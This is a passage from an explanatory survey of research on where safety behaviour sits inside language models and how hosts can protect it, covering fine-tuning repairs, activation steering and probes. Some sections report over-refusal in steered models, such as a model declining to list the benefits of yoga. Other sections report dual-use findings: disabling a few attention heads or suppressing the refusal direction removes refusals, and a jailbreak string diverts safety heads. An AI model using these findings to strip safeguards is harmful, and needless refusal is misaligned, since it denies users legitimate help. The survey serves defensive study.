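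Wei and colleagues also measured how much the safety and ordinary weights overlap in each part of the network. They took the top 5% of weights for each purpose and divided the number in both groups by the number in at least one (the *Jaccard index*). If each group has 100 weights and they share 20, the index is 20/180, or about 0.11. The overlap was lower in feed-forward blocks than in attention blocks, and the ranks showed the same pattern. Editing feed-forward weights for safety should therefore be less likely to damage the model's ordinary abilities than editing attention weights.

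This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that 77% of the safety neurons in the same model were in attention blocks. Attention blocks can contain most of the components that refusals depend on and also share more of them with ordinary tasks.

### Single attention heads

Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat and found that more than half of the probes could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the heads with the best probes isolated safety less well than set difference did. Hundreds of heads contain information about harm, and the model evidently doesn't need most of them to refuse.

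Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, tested what happens when a head stops working. For a harmful request $q$, they compared the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the head $h$:

$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\,p(q;\theta)\;\|\;p(q;\theta \setminus h)\,\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are. Suppose an intact model begins its answer with "I'm" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. If disabling a head changes this to 88% and 12%, the head's score is about 0.002. If the split becomes 50–50, the score is about 0.37. Refusals nearly always start in similar ways, so Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a head with a high score helps produce the refusal.

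Disabling the top-scoring head for each request, which affects about 0.006% of the parameters, raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7B-chat. In Vicuna-7B, another model built on Llama 2, the rate rose from 27% to 55%. To find heads that matter for harmful requests in general, the researchers measured how far the main directions of the final layer's activations rotated when a head was disabled, and built up groups one head at a time. Disabling a group of three heads raised the attack success rate to about 72% in the Llama model. Disabling larger groups lowered the rate again because the model began to produce nonsense, which the grader counted as a failed attack.

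This is a far smaller region than Wei and colleagues' 3%. The method has no subtraction step, so it could have picked heads that the model needs for everything. Zhou and colleagues checked for this afterwards and found only a small loss on five tests of general ability.

It is less clear that these heads contain a safeguard. Zhou and colleagues disabled heads either by making them attend equally to every earlier token, so that they no longer picked out particular words, or by shrinking their output to almost nothing. When they searched for generally important heads, spreading a head's attention evenly raised the attack success rate by more than 60 percentage points on average, while shrinking its output raised it by 2 points or less. The two methods also identified almost entirely different heads.

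Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads work by extracting the crucial words from a request, and that other components can compensate when a head's output is removed. Alternatively, a head whose attention is spread evenly may write misleading information to the residual stream. The damage would then come from what the broken head adds, and the model might work well without that head. A developer deciding which heads to protect would want to know which explanation is right.

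Other experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that the heads acquired this role before any safety training. Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B were trained differently from the same base model, but share many of their safety heads. When the researchers restored only the chat model's attention weights to their base-model values, it stayed nearly as safe as before. So attention in this model seems to supply information about the request that it learned to extract during pre-training, and most of what safety training changed must be elsewhere. That fits the lower overlap in feed-forward blocks, and it implies that restoring the attention weights after damaging fine-tuning might not be enough to bring back refusals.

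*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also found safety concentrated in a small subset of heads, using a search guided by the refusal direction (the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests). It reports that successful jailbreaks often work by bypassing those heads, and examines whether developers could spread safety over more heads, as SafeNeuron does with neurons.

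### A block of middle layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied safety at the much coarser scale of whole layers. They used a two-stage search to locate a small set of consecutive layers in the middle of the network that are crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones.

The first takes the activation vector at the last token of a question in each layer and compares it between questions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some pairs consist of two normal questions, and others of a normal and a malicious one. In the earliest layers, both kinds of pair are about equally similar. From a certain depth, the mixed pairs become less similar than the normal pairs, so the model has begun to represent malicious questions differently. According to Gahyun Baek's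 seminar slides on the paper, the pre-trained versions of the models did not show this gap, which suggests that alignment training produced it.

The gap gives only a rough range of layers. To find its edges, Li and colleagues multiply all the weights in a candidate block by a number slightly above 1 and count how many harmless questions with alarming words the model wrongly refuses. They then extend the block by a layer and count again. If the new layer is involved in safety, amplifying it makes the model more cautious, and refusals increase. If it isn't, including it dilutes the effect.

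| Model | Safety layers | Layers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 32 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6–14 | 32 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 6–11 | 18 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 11–15 | 32 |

*Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning* (SPPFT), a safeguard from Li and colleagues, keeps these layers fixed while a customer trains the others. Models trained this way gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned models, performed similarly on tasks, and took less computation to train. Freezing a layer is also much easier for a fine-tuning service than tracking 200 million scattered weights.

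The evidence is limited, however. Baek points out that the study used few models and a private dataset of 721 items, and did not test strong and varied jailbreaks. The reasoning also has a gap, because layers other than those where a distinction becomes visible might learn to ignore it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that freezing layers can preserve refusals when a few harmful examples accidentally enter the training data, but does not stop a deliberate attacker.

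### Repair after fine-tuning

A host can let a customer's fine-tuning run normally and correct the weights afterwards, instead of restricting what the customer can train. The host still has the original model, so it can see exactly what changed. This suits a fine-tuning service but not a downloaded model, because whoever downloads it could skip the correction.

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, base their repair on a comparison that anyone can make for many open-weight models. Developers often publish both a base model and a chat model, and the difference between their weights,

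$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}},$$

records what alignment training did to each matrix. Hsu and colleagues assume that a fine-tuning update is dangerous when it points away from $V$. For each matrix, they project the LoRA update $\Delta W$ onto $V$ and calculate the cosine similarity between the original update and the projected one. If it falls below a threshold, they replace the update with its projection. The procedure needs no training and no safety data.

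As a two-dimensional example of the rule, suppose alignment training moved the weights only along the horizontal axis and the threshold is 0.35. Projecting an update of (3, 4) onto that axis gives (3, 0). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.6, which is above the threshold, so the update is unchanged. Projecting (1, 4) gives (1, 0), with a similarity of 0.24, so (1, 0) replaces the update.

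In a real model, $V$ may be square and have no redundant directions. Its directions then fill the whole space, and an exact projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues' main results use a formula that takes less compute, $VV^{\top}/\lVert V\rVert_F$, where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the overall size of $V$. This formula scales the update along each direction according to how strongly alignment training changed the weights there. In practice, Safe LoRA mostly weakens the update along the directions that alignment training changed least, rather than removing the unsafe part completely.

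The tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The summarisation data contained 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples, and summaries were scored by their overlap with a reference summary. The other two datasets were scored out of 10 for general quality.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Attack success, LoRA alone | With Safe LoRA | Task score, LoRA alone | With Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
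| Llama 2, summaries plus harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3, summaries plus harmful examples | 20.6% | 10.3% | 49.4% | 49.0% |
| Llama 2, harmless general instructions | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.06 | 5.62 |
| Llama 2, harmful examples only | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.54 | 6.34 |

The summarisation results are the most useful. The models scored 34% and 29% on summaries before fine-tuning, and Safe LoRA preserved nearly all of their improvement. It also removed about 86% of the rise in attack success that fine-tuning had caused in Llama 2, and about 72% in Llama 3. The last row is weaker evidence, because Hsu and colleagues projected every layer and the repaired model scored almost the same as the original Llama 2 (3.0% and 6.31 for the original). The repair may simply have cancelled the fine-tuning. That is the right outcome when the data contain nothing worth learning, but it is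 not a demanding test of the method.

The number of layers to project has to be chosen for each model. Projecting about 11% of layers was a good compromise for Llama 2 and 35% for Llama 3, and projecting more reduced the task score. Projection also shrinks the update, which might alone explain its benefit. Lee and colleagues found that on Llama-3.1-8B, a projection of this type worked better than shrinking the whole update by a matching amount, but lost that advantage against attackers who had adapted to such defences.

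### Finer repairs

Projecting a whole matrix can damage weights that the customer's task depends on. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, therefore replace only the safety-critical weights within the LoRA matrices. They need a healthy source for the replacements, and make one by exaggerating the effect of safety training. If $W_0$ is the LoRA weight before preference training (which teaches the model to favour safer answers) and $W_a$ the weight after it, the reference weight is

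$$W_e = (1+\beta)\,W_a - \beta\, W_0.$$

In the reference model, a weight that training moved from 0.2 to 0.3 would become 0.35 with $\beta = 0.5$. Yi and colleagues use a version of ActSVD to find the fifth of this model's weights that are most relevant to safety. After the customer's fine-tuning, they compare those weights with the reference, layer by layer. The layers that have drifted furthest are the most likely to get a transplant, which overwrites the safety-critical weights with the reference values and leaves the others as the customer trained them.

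The researchers tested NLSR on a Llama-3-8B model that they had safety-trained themselves. They fine-tuned it on SST-2, a task of judging whether film reviews are positive, with between 1% and 30% harmful examples mixed in. The fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 61.1% of harmful questions on average. NLSR reduced this to 22.8%, and accuracy on the reviews was 95.1%, compared with 94.8% without the repair. On a news classification task, NLSR reduced unsafe answers from 55.7% to 19.7% and accuracy from 88.8% to 87.8%.

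NLSR can transplant only what the original safety training put in the weights. When that training consisted of imitating good answers, with no preference training, NLSR reduced unsafe answers only from 53.3% to 46.6%, probably because there was too little difference between $W_a$ and $W_0$ to amplify.

Han, Zhao and colleagues combine several of these ideas in *Multi-Level Safety Continual Projection for Fine-Tuned Large Language Models without Retraining* (2025). They compare a base model with its chat version to find the critical layers, where harmful and harmless prompts diverge most sharply. In Llama 3.1 8B, these are layers 10 to 15. They score each unit on harmful prompts and again on harmless ones, multiplying its summed weights by its average activation, and then select safety units with a set difference like Wei and colleagues'. The critical layers get a larger quota of these units.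 Finally, they apply a projection like Safe LoRA's, but only to the LoRA weights of the selected units.

In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on harmless general instructions, this repair changed 5.4% of the parameters. It reduced an AI judge's harmfulness rating from 2.94 to 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the attack success rate from 55% to 14%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rating fell from 2.28 to 1.37 and the attack success rate from 25% to 14%. Another AI judge preferred the repaired models' answers to the unrepaired models' answers slightly more than half the time, so general quality did not suffer.

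Han and colleagues also moved the larger quota to other depths. Layers 10 to 15 worked best, while layers near the start or end gave weaker protection. This supports the general idea that safety layers are in the middle of the model, although Li and colleagues had placed them at layers 6 to 12 in the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When Han and colleagues repeated the repair for particular kinds of harm, they had already corrected most of the units they selected. Adding terrorism as a category, for example, required changing less than 1% of the parameters.

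Both of these later papers tested Safe LoRA on models fine-tuned on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. Yi and colleagues mixed in 5% harmful examples and report the percentage of unsafe answers, whereas Han and colleagues report the judge's rating out of 10:

| Study and measure | No repair | Safe LoRA | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues: unsafe answers | 53.2% | 45.0% | 15.4% |
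| Yi and colleagues: maths accuracy | 51.0% | 27.2% | 55.6% |
| Han and colleagues: harmfulness rating | 3.95 | 2.18 | 1.94 |
| Han and colleagues: maths accuracy | 54.2% | 52.2% | 53.2% |

Safe LoRA nearly halves the model's maths accuracy in one study and lowers it by two points in the other. Different settings probably explain much of the gap. Yi and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.6, well above the 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues chose for summaries, and a higher threshold means that more layers are projected. A host would have to tune the method for each task, and researchers testing a competitor's method have less reason to tune it well. Han and colleagues' own method also looks weaker here than on general instructions. By their keyword count, the attack success rate fell only from 58% to 45%.

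The newest repair, *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), returns to whole layers but uses only two of them. Much as Li and colleagues did, it amplifies and weakens each layer in turn and counts how often the model refuses harmless but alarming questions. Amplifying some layers makes the model refuse more and amplifying others makes it refuse less, by amounts that vary between layers. After the customer's fine-tuning, *SLDR* trains a small LoRA adapter on the layer that raises refusals most when amplified and the one that lowers them most, using 100 harmful prompts with safe answers.

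For each request, the system compares the activations at one of the two layers with stored examples of harmful and harmless prompts, and switches the adapter on only if the request is closer to the harmful ones. With Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on film reviews, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 11.5% to 0.1%, while accuracy fell from 92.4% to 92.3%. With Mistral-7B, the unsafe share fell from 49.4% to 0.1%, and accuracy from 95.2% to 95.1%.

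Those accuracy figures mostly reflect the switch that turns the adapter on or off. A film review looks nothing like a harmful request, so the customer's model answers it with the adapter off, as it would have without any repair. A harder test would be a fine-tuned medical or chemistry assistant, whose legitimate questions resemble the harmful examples and could turn the adapter on.

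## Safeguards that steer activations along a direction

SLDR's switch works because harmful and harmless requests produce measurably different activations. Some researchers conclude from this that a developer can steer a running model by pushing its residual stream along the direction that separates the two kinds of request, without having to find or retrain the components behind the difference.

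### Finding a direction and steering along it

The usual way to find such a direction is *difference-in-means*. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the residual stream at the same layer and token position each time, and averages each set. The *refusal direction* is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

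Averaging cancels much of what varies from one request to the next, such as topic and length. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, the harmful mean is (3, 1) and the harmless mean is (1, 1). Then r, the difference between them, is (2, 0). The second number in r is 0 because its average is the same in both sets.

To steer the model, an operator adds a multiple of a vector $v$ to the activation $h$ at one or more layers:

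$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $v$ is the refusal direction and $\alpha$ is 1, the average harmless request moves from (1, 1) to (3, 1), where the average harmful request started.

Suppose this toy model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 2. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request so that its activation is (1.5, 0.5), and the model answers it. Steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ adds (1, 0), which moves the request to (2.5, 0.5), so the model refuses. A harmless question about killing a process on a computer, at (1.6, 1.6), moves to (2.6, 1.6), so the model refuses that too. No value of $\alpha$ makes the model refuse the jailbreak but answer the computer question, because the jailbreak starts with a lower first number. Most proposals for using steering as a safeguard try to avoid this problem.

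### The evidence that one direction influences refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, which gave one candidate direction for each layer and each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They kept the candidate that worked best on a separate set of instructions.

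Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests and barely changed their scores on tests of knowledge and maths. The suppression result shows that the models normally depend on this direction when they refuse. Adding the direction could not show this alone, because a large enough push in many directions might disrupt a model.

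Arditi and colleagues also studied how a jailbreak affects the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. When they appended a string that stops the model from refusing, the activations for harmful requests along that direction became similar to those for harmless ones. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. They tested only one string on one small model, but the result suggests that when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal direction, an operator might counter it by adding the direction back.

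It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, and other researchers have since found evidence of several refusal directions.

### Contrastive activation addition

An earlier method takes its direction from answers instead of requests. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used pairs of prompts containing the same multiple-choice question. One prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, such as refusing, and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. Everything before the letter is identical, so the difference in activations at the letter has little to do with the question's subject. They averaged this difference over many pairs and added the result to the activations at every token after the user's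 prompt.

On 50 test questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78. Adding the vector raised this to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.56. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to refuse raised the probability more than adding the vector did, to 0.95. Using both the prompt and the added vector gave a slightly lower probability than the prompt alone, 0.92.

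*Contrastive activation addition* therefore has a modest effect on refusal. The test doesn't separate harmful compliance from over-refusal, so it provides little evidence about the method's value as a safeguard. It is also unclear how far the effect extends beyond multiple-choice questions. Panickssery and colleagues report that their vectors changed free-form answers too, but Arditi and colleagues, who include Panickssery, describe the refusal vector as ineffective in long-form text.

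*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points to a weakness of adding a fixed amount: it ignores how much of the behaviour the model already shows. In the toy example, a request already at 3 gets the same push as one at 1.5. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made the text worse, which limits how far $\alpha$ can be raised to compensate.

### Steering only when a request looks harmful

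Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a second direction that decides whether to steer at all. Their method, CAST, uses a *condition vector* $c$, which represents harmful requests, alongside the vector $v$ that produces refusal:

$$h' = h + f(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad f(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

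Here $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$, and sim is cosine similarity. The score measures how closely the activation lines up with the condition vector, regardless of the activation's length. If the condition vector in the toy model is (1, −1), the jailbreak at (1.5, 0.5) scores about 0.45 and the computer question at (1.6, 1.6) scores 0. With a threshold $\theta$ of 0.3, only the jailbreak gets the push.

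To build the condition vector, Lee and colleagues contrasted 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, covering 45 kinds of harm, with ordinary instructions. Instead of subtracting averages, they took the direction along which the pooled examples varied most. An automated search then chose the layer and the threshold. They tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, including these three:

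| Model | Harmful requests not refused, before | With CAST | Harmless requests refused, before | With CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 54.2% | 9.3% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 46.9% | 13.8% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 80.7% | 16.7% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

On the same prompts, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has had extensive safety training, failed to refuse 23.8% of the harmful requests and refused 2.0% of the harmless ones. By that comparison, CAST made models with weak safety training refuse reasonably well without changing their weights.

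An operator can also combine condition vectors into rules, such as refusing anything that involves hate speech or legal advice. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one subject, which might suit a health assistant. This worked best when the allowed subject was unlike the others. For example, restricting a model to hate speech blocked other requests more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions.

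But the main test was easy at both ends. The harmful prompts were plain requests instead of jailbreaks, and the harmless ones were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, set CAST a harder test, with seven kinds of jailbreak and a set of harmless questions that sound alarming. They also tried adding the refusal direction to every request. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the over-refusal rate:

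| Steering | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0%, 7.6% | 79.4%, 2.8% | 75.3%, 18.0% |
| Every request | 0.0%, 96.0% | 0.0%, 28.4% | 0.6%, 94.0% |
| CAST | 19.4%, 10.0% | 32.7%, 6.4% | 27.0%, 23.6% |
| AlphaSteer | 8.1%, 8.8% | 2.7%, 4.4% | 1.8%, 20.8% |

Steering every request stops nearly every attack, but it also makes two of the three models refuse almost everything that sounds alarming. CAST scored zero on two maths tests in all three models, although it otherwise looks like a reasonable compromise. Sheng and colleagues think its condition for steering wrongly classified maths problems as harmful requests. An over-refusal test made up of alarming questions would not have revealed this problem.

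AlphaSteer, their own method, has no on-off switch. It multiplies the activation by a learned matrix $\Delta$ and adds the result:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The matrix $\Delta$ is chosen to map harmless activations to roughly zero and harmful ones to roughly the refusal direction. In the toy model, the matrix that maps $(x, y)$ to $(x - y, 0)$ does this exactly, taking the harmless mean (1, 1) to (0, 0) and the harmful mean (3, 1) to the refusal direction (2, 0). With $\lambda = 1$, the jailbreak at (1.5, 0.5) moves to (2.5, 0.5) and the model refuses, while the computer question at (1.6, 1.6) stays where it is.

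Activations from harmless requests vary at least a little in almost every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions with the least variation as if they had none, and let steering depend only on those. This protects harmless requests only as well as the sample used to measure the variation represents them, so a host whose customers ask unusual questions should include some of those questions in the sample.

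### Whether a fixed direction is enough

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on predefined directions. When they plotted activations from seven families of jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B, the families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless requests. Steering along a fixed direction might therefore work against some families but not others. They note that a three-dimensional plot can't show whether the full activation space contains a shared direction.

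Their alternative, TERM, monitors how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. If attention during the answer stays more spread out than it was while the model processed the prompt, TERM scales down or even reverses what one layer adds to the stream. It never specifies a direction. They compared it with several steering methods on nearly the same attacks that Sheng and colleagues used, and on two over-refusal tests. The cells again give attack success, then over-refusal:

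| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9%, 5.6% | 58.6%, 5.0% | 69.7%, 13.7% |
| CAST | 36.6%, 5.0% | 58.0%, 4.4% | 65.9%, 18.1% |
| AdaSteer | 8.1%, 2.1% | 8.3%, 8.9% | 14.1%, 7.2% |
| TERM | 3.0%, 1.4% | 1.6%, 0.6% | 10.7%, 6.8% |

CAST hardly protects Qwen and Gemma here, although it cut successful attacks on both by more than half in the *AlphaSteer* test. A likely reason for the difference is the threshold, since CAST triggered on every maths problem in the *AlphaSteer* test but seems to have triggered too rarely here. An operator can't expect a threshold tuned on one set of prompts to work on another.

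According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), AdaSteer adjusts the strength of steering for each request, using one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. AdaSteer came fairly close to TERM, so the results count against steering at a fixed strength more than against directions in general. Dang and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

Steering can also do more than make a model refuse. *ALTSTEER* combines a push toward refusal with a push toward a constructive alternative. The goal is similar to that of OpenAI's safe-completions training.

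### Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has a direction $d$ and a strength $z$, which is zero for most tokens. If an operator fixes one feature's strength at a chosen value $k$ and leaves the rest of the activation alone, the effect is

$$h' = h + (k - z)\,d$$

Setting a feature to a fixed value $k$ is steering with a strength that depends on the input. If $k$ is 10, a token whose feature is already at 4 gets a push of 6, and one at 0 gets a push of 10. This answers the objection to fixed additions, but the operator still steers harmless requests.

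In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They recorded which features were active while the model refused a single dangerous request, and found fewer than 100 candidates for steering. They then amplified candidates on 250 varied prompts and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently.

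| Measure | No steering | Feature fixed at 10 | Feature fixed at 12 | Safety system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests not refused (WildGuard) | 41.7% | 9.4% | 4.0% | 30.5% |
| Success of multi-turn jailbreaks | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |

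Few people would use a model that refuses about two-fifths of harmless requests, even though the feature used to steer it was found from one refusal and works across many kinds of harm. A plain system prompt did slightly better than steering against multi-turn attacks. With the prompt, the model refused fewer of the harmless requests in WildGuard, which includes prompts modelled on real jailbreaks, but more of those in XSTest, which only sound alarming. Steering Llama 3.1 8B in the same way halved the share of harmful WildGuard requests that the model failed to refuse, from 40.2% to 20.0%, and raised over-refusal there from 3.1% to 11.9%. (The paper gives a rise from 8.0% to 60.65% on XSTest, but the second figure is identical to the steered model's maths score and may be a misprint.) Steering also lowered both models' scores on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only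 when a separate classifier is unsure about a request.

They steered after the sixth layer because their autoencoder trained best there, but that layer may have been a poor choice. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) found the main safety features of three newer small models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B) in the last 15% to 20% of the layers. In the Gemma and Qwen models, the highest-ranked of these features also lost the most activation under attack, so they would be natural candidates to amplify.

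### Keeping a model in its usual character

A developer might also steer behaviours other than refusal. Many jailbreaks ask the model to play a character who would help with anything, and a model can also slip out of its usual role during a long conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from that role.

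In one experiment, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and also as the normal assistant. The *assistant axis* is another difference in means, the average activation of the normal assistant minus the average over the roles. In simulated conversations about code, the models' activations stayed near the assistant end of this axis. They drifted away from it when a user confided emotional distress or pressed the model about its own consciousness, and activations further from the assistant end tended to precede more harmful answers.

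Lu and colleagues' safeguard, *activation capping*, sets a limit on that drift:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

The vector $v$ is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the activation extends along it. If this is at least $\tau$, the formula changes nothing. If it is lower, the formula raises it to exactly $\tau$. With $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 2$, an activation of (3, 1) stays as it is and one of (0.5, 1) becomes (2, 1). (Despite the name, the limit here is a minimum.)

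Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-play data, which is close to the assistant's average, so capping probably nudges many ordinary answers slightly. Capping was useful only when it covered several layers at once. It worked best at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

With these settings, capping reduced harmful responses to 1,100 role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the jailbreaks worked between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed. The reduction may be a little smaller on other jailbreaks, since the researchers used these ones to choose the settings.

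None of the four capability tests measures over-refusal. Some indirect evidence comes from a related experiment, in which the researchers added the assistant axis to every token instead of capping. Refusals rose slightly in some models, but the models mostly redirected the user to a harmless answer. Capping also helped in conversations where nobody was attempting a jailbreak. In one, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's growing delusion that they had discovered a new kind of mind. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen responded more cautiously.

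Lu and colleagues did not test frontier or mixture-of-experts models, and they turned off Qwen's thinking mode. Turning it off may matter a good deal, because *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that a model's written reasoning disrupts simple steering along one refusal direction. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) had only partial success with steering. Adding a direction extracted from jailbreak prompts raised a Gemma model's refusal rate on jailbreaks from 7% to about 34%, and the rate of false refusals differed between the two models in the experiment.

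### Who has to apply the steering

Steering is practical for a company that hosts its own model. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to compute a vector for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with ten minutes on two for fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. The saving in memory may matter more than the time saved, because finding a vector only requires running the model, without the extra calculations of training. A few hundred examples can be enough to find one. Ostermann and colleagues rate steering by simple differences between activations as efficient in both data and computing, but they list the data and computing needs of methods that use a sparse autoencoder as drawbacks.

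The operator can change the strength or threshold of the steering at any time, use different rules for different customers, and return to the original model by turning the steering off. Steering doesn't have to slow the model much. Dang and colleagues measured TERM at 94% of the unsteered model's speed, and CAST was about as fast.

All of this assumes that whoever runs the model wants the safeguard. The operator needs access to the activations at the chosen layers and software that changes them during every answer. A company that only sends text to someone else's model has to rely on the host to add steering. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the steering code, like any other separate code, unless the developer has stored the vector in the weights.

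## Safeguards that read activations without changing them

Steering applied to a harmless request by mistake can spoil the answer, as CAST did with maths problems. A developer can avoid that kind of damage by reading activations without changing them. A probe reads the residual stream while the model works, and software outside the model decides how to respond to the result. It might stop the answer, run a stronger classifier, switch to a weaker model or save the conversation for a person to review. If it does nothing, the answer is the same as it would have been without the probe.

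Separating detection from action also lets a host test a probe on real traffic for a month, count its mistakes and adjust the threshold before the probe blocks anyone.

### How a linear probe works

A *linear probe* multiplies each number in an activation $x$ by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

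To train it, a developer runs the model on examples labelled harmful or harmless, stores the activations, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels, without changing the model's own weights.

In the two-number toy model from the previous section, let $w$ be (4, −4) and $b$ be −2. The disguised jailbreak at (1.5, 0.5) scores 2, which gives a probability of 88%. The question about killing a computer process, at (1.6, 1.6), scores −2, which gives 12%. Unlike a fixed push along the refusal direction, the probe can separate the two prompts, because it uses both numbers.

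Probes need very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

### From token scores to one decision

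A probe can score every token, so the host has to combine thousands of scores into one. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten in a row are harmful and score 5, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, so the prompt looks harmless. Taking the highest score would catch it, but a single odd token in a harmless prompt could then trigger a false alarm. A compromise is to average each run of ten tokens and take the highest average. The harmful passage still gets 5, while a single token scoring 5 among tokens scoring −1 gets only −0.4.

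Cunningham and colleagues average over 16 tokens during training. In use, they keep a moving average $m$ of the scores $s$, which requires storing only one number between tokens:

$$m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$$

Training the probe is also difficult because each label covers a whole conversation. Two conversations might open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one might later turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm on the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to tokens that the probe currently scores as harmful. This reduces the effect of the harmless opening in a harmful conversation and heavily penalizes the probe for confidently flagging tokens in a harmless one.

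In one test, a probe read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

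### Why a false-positive rate of 1% is too high

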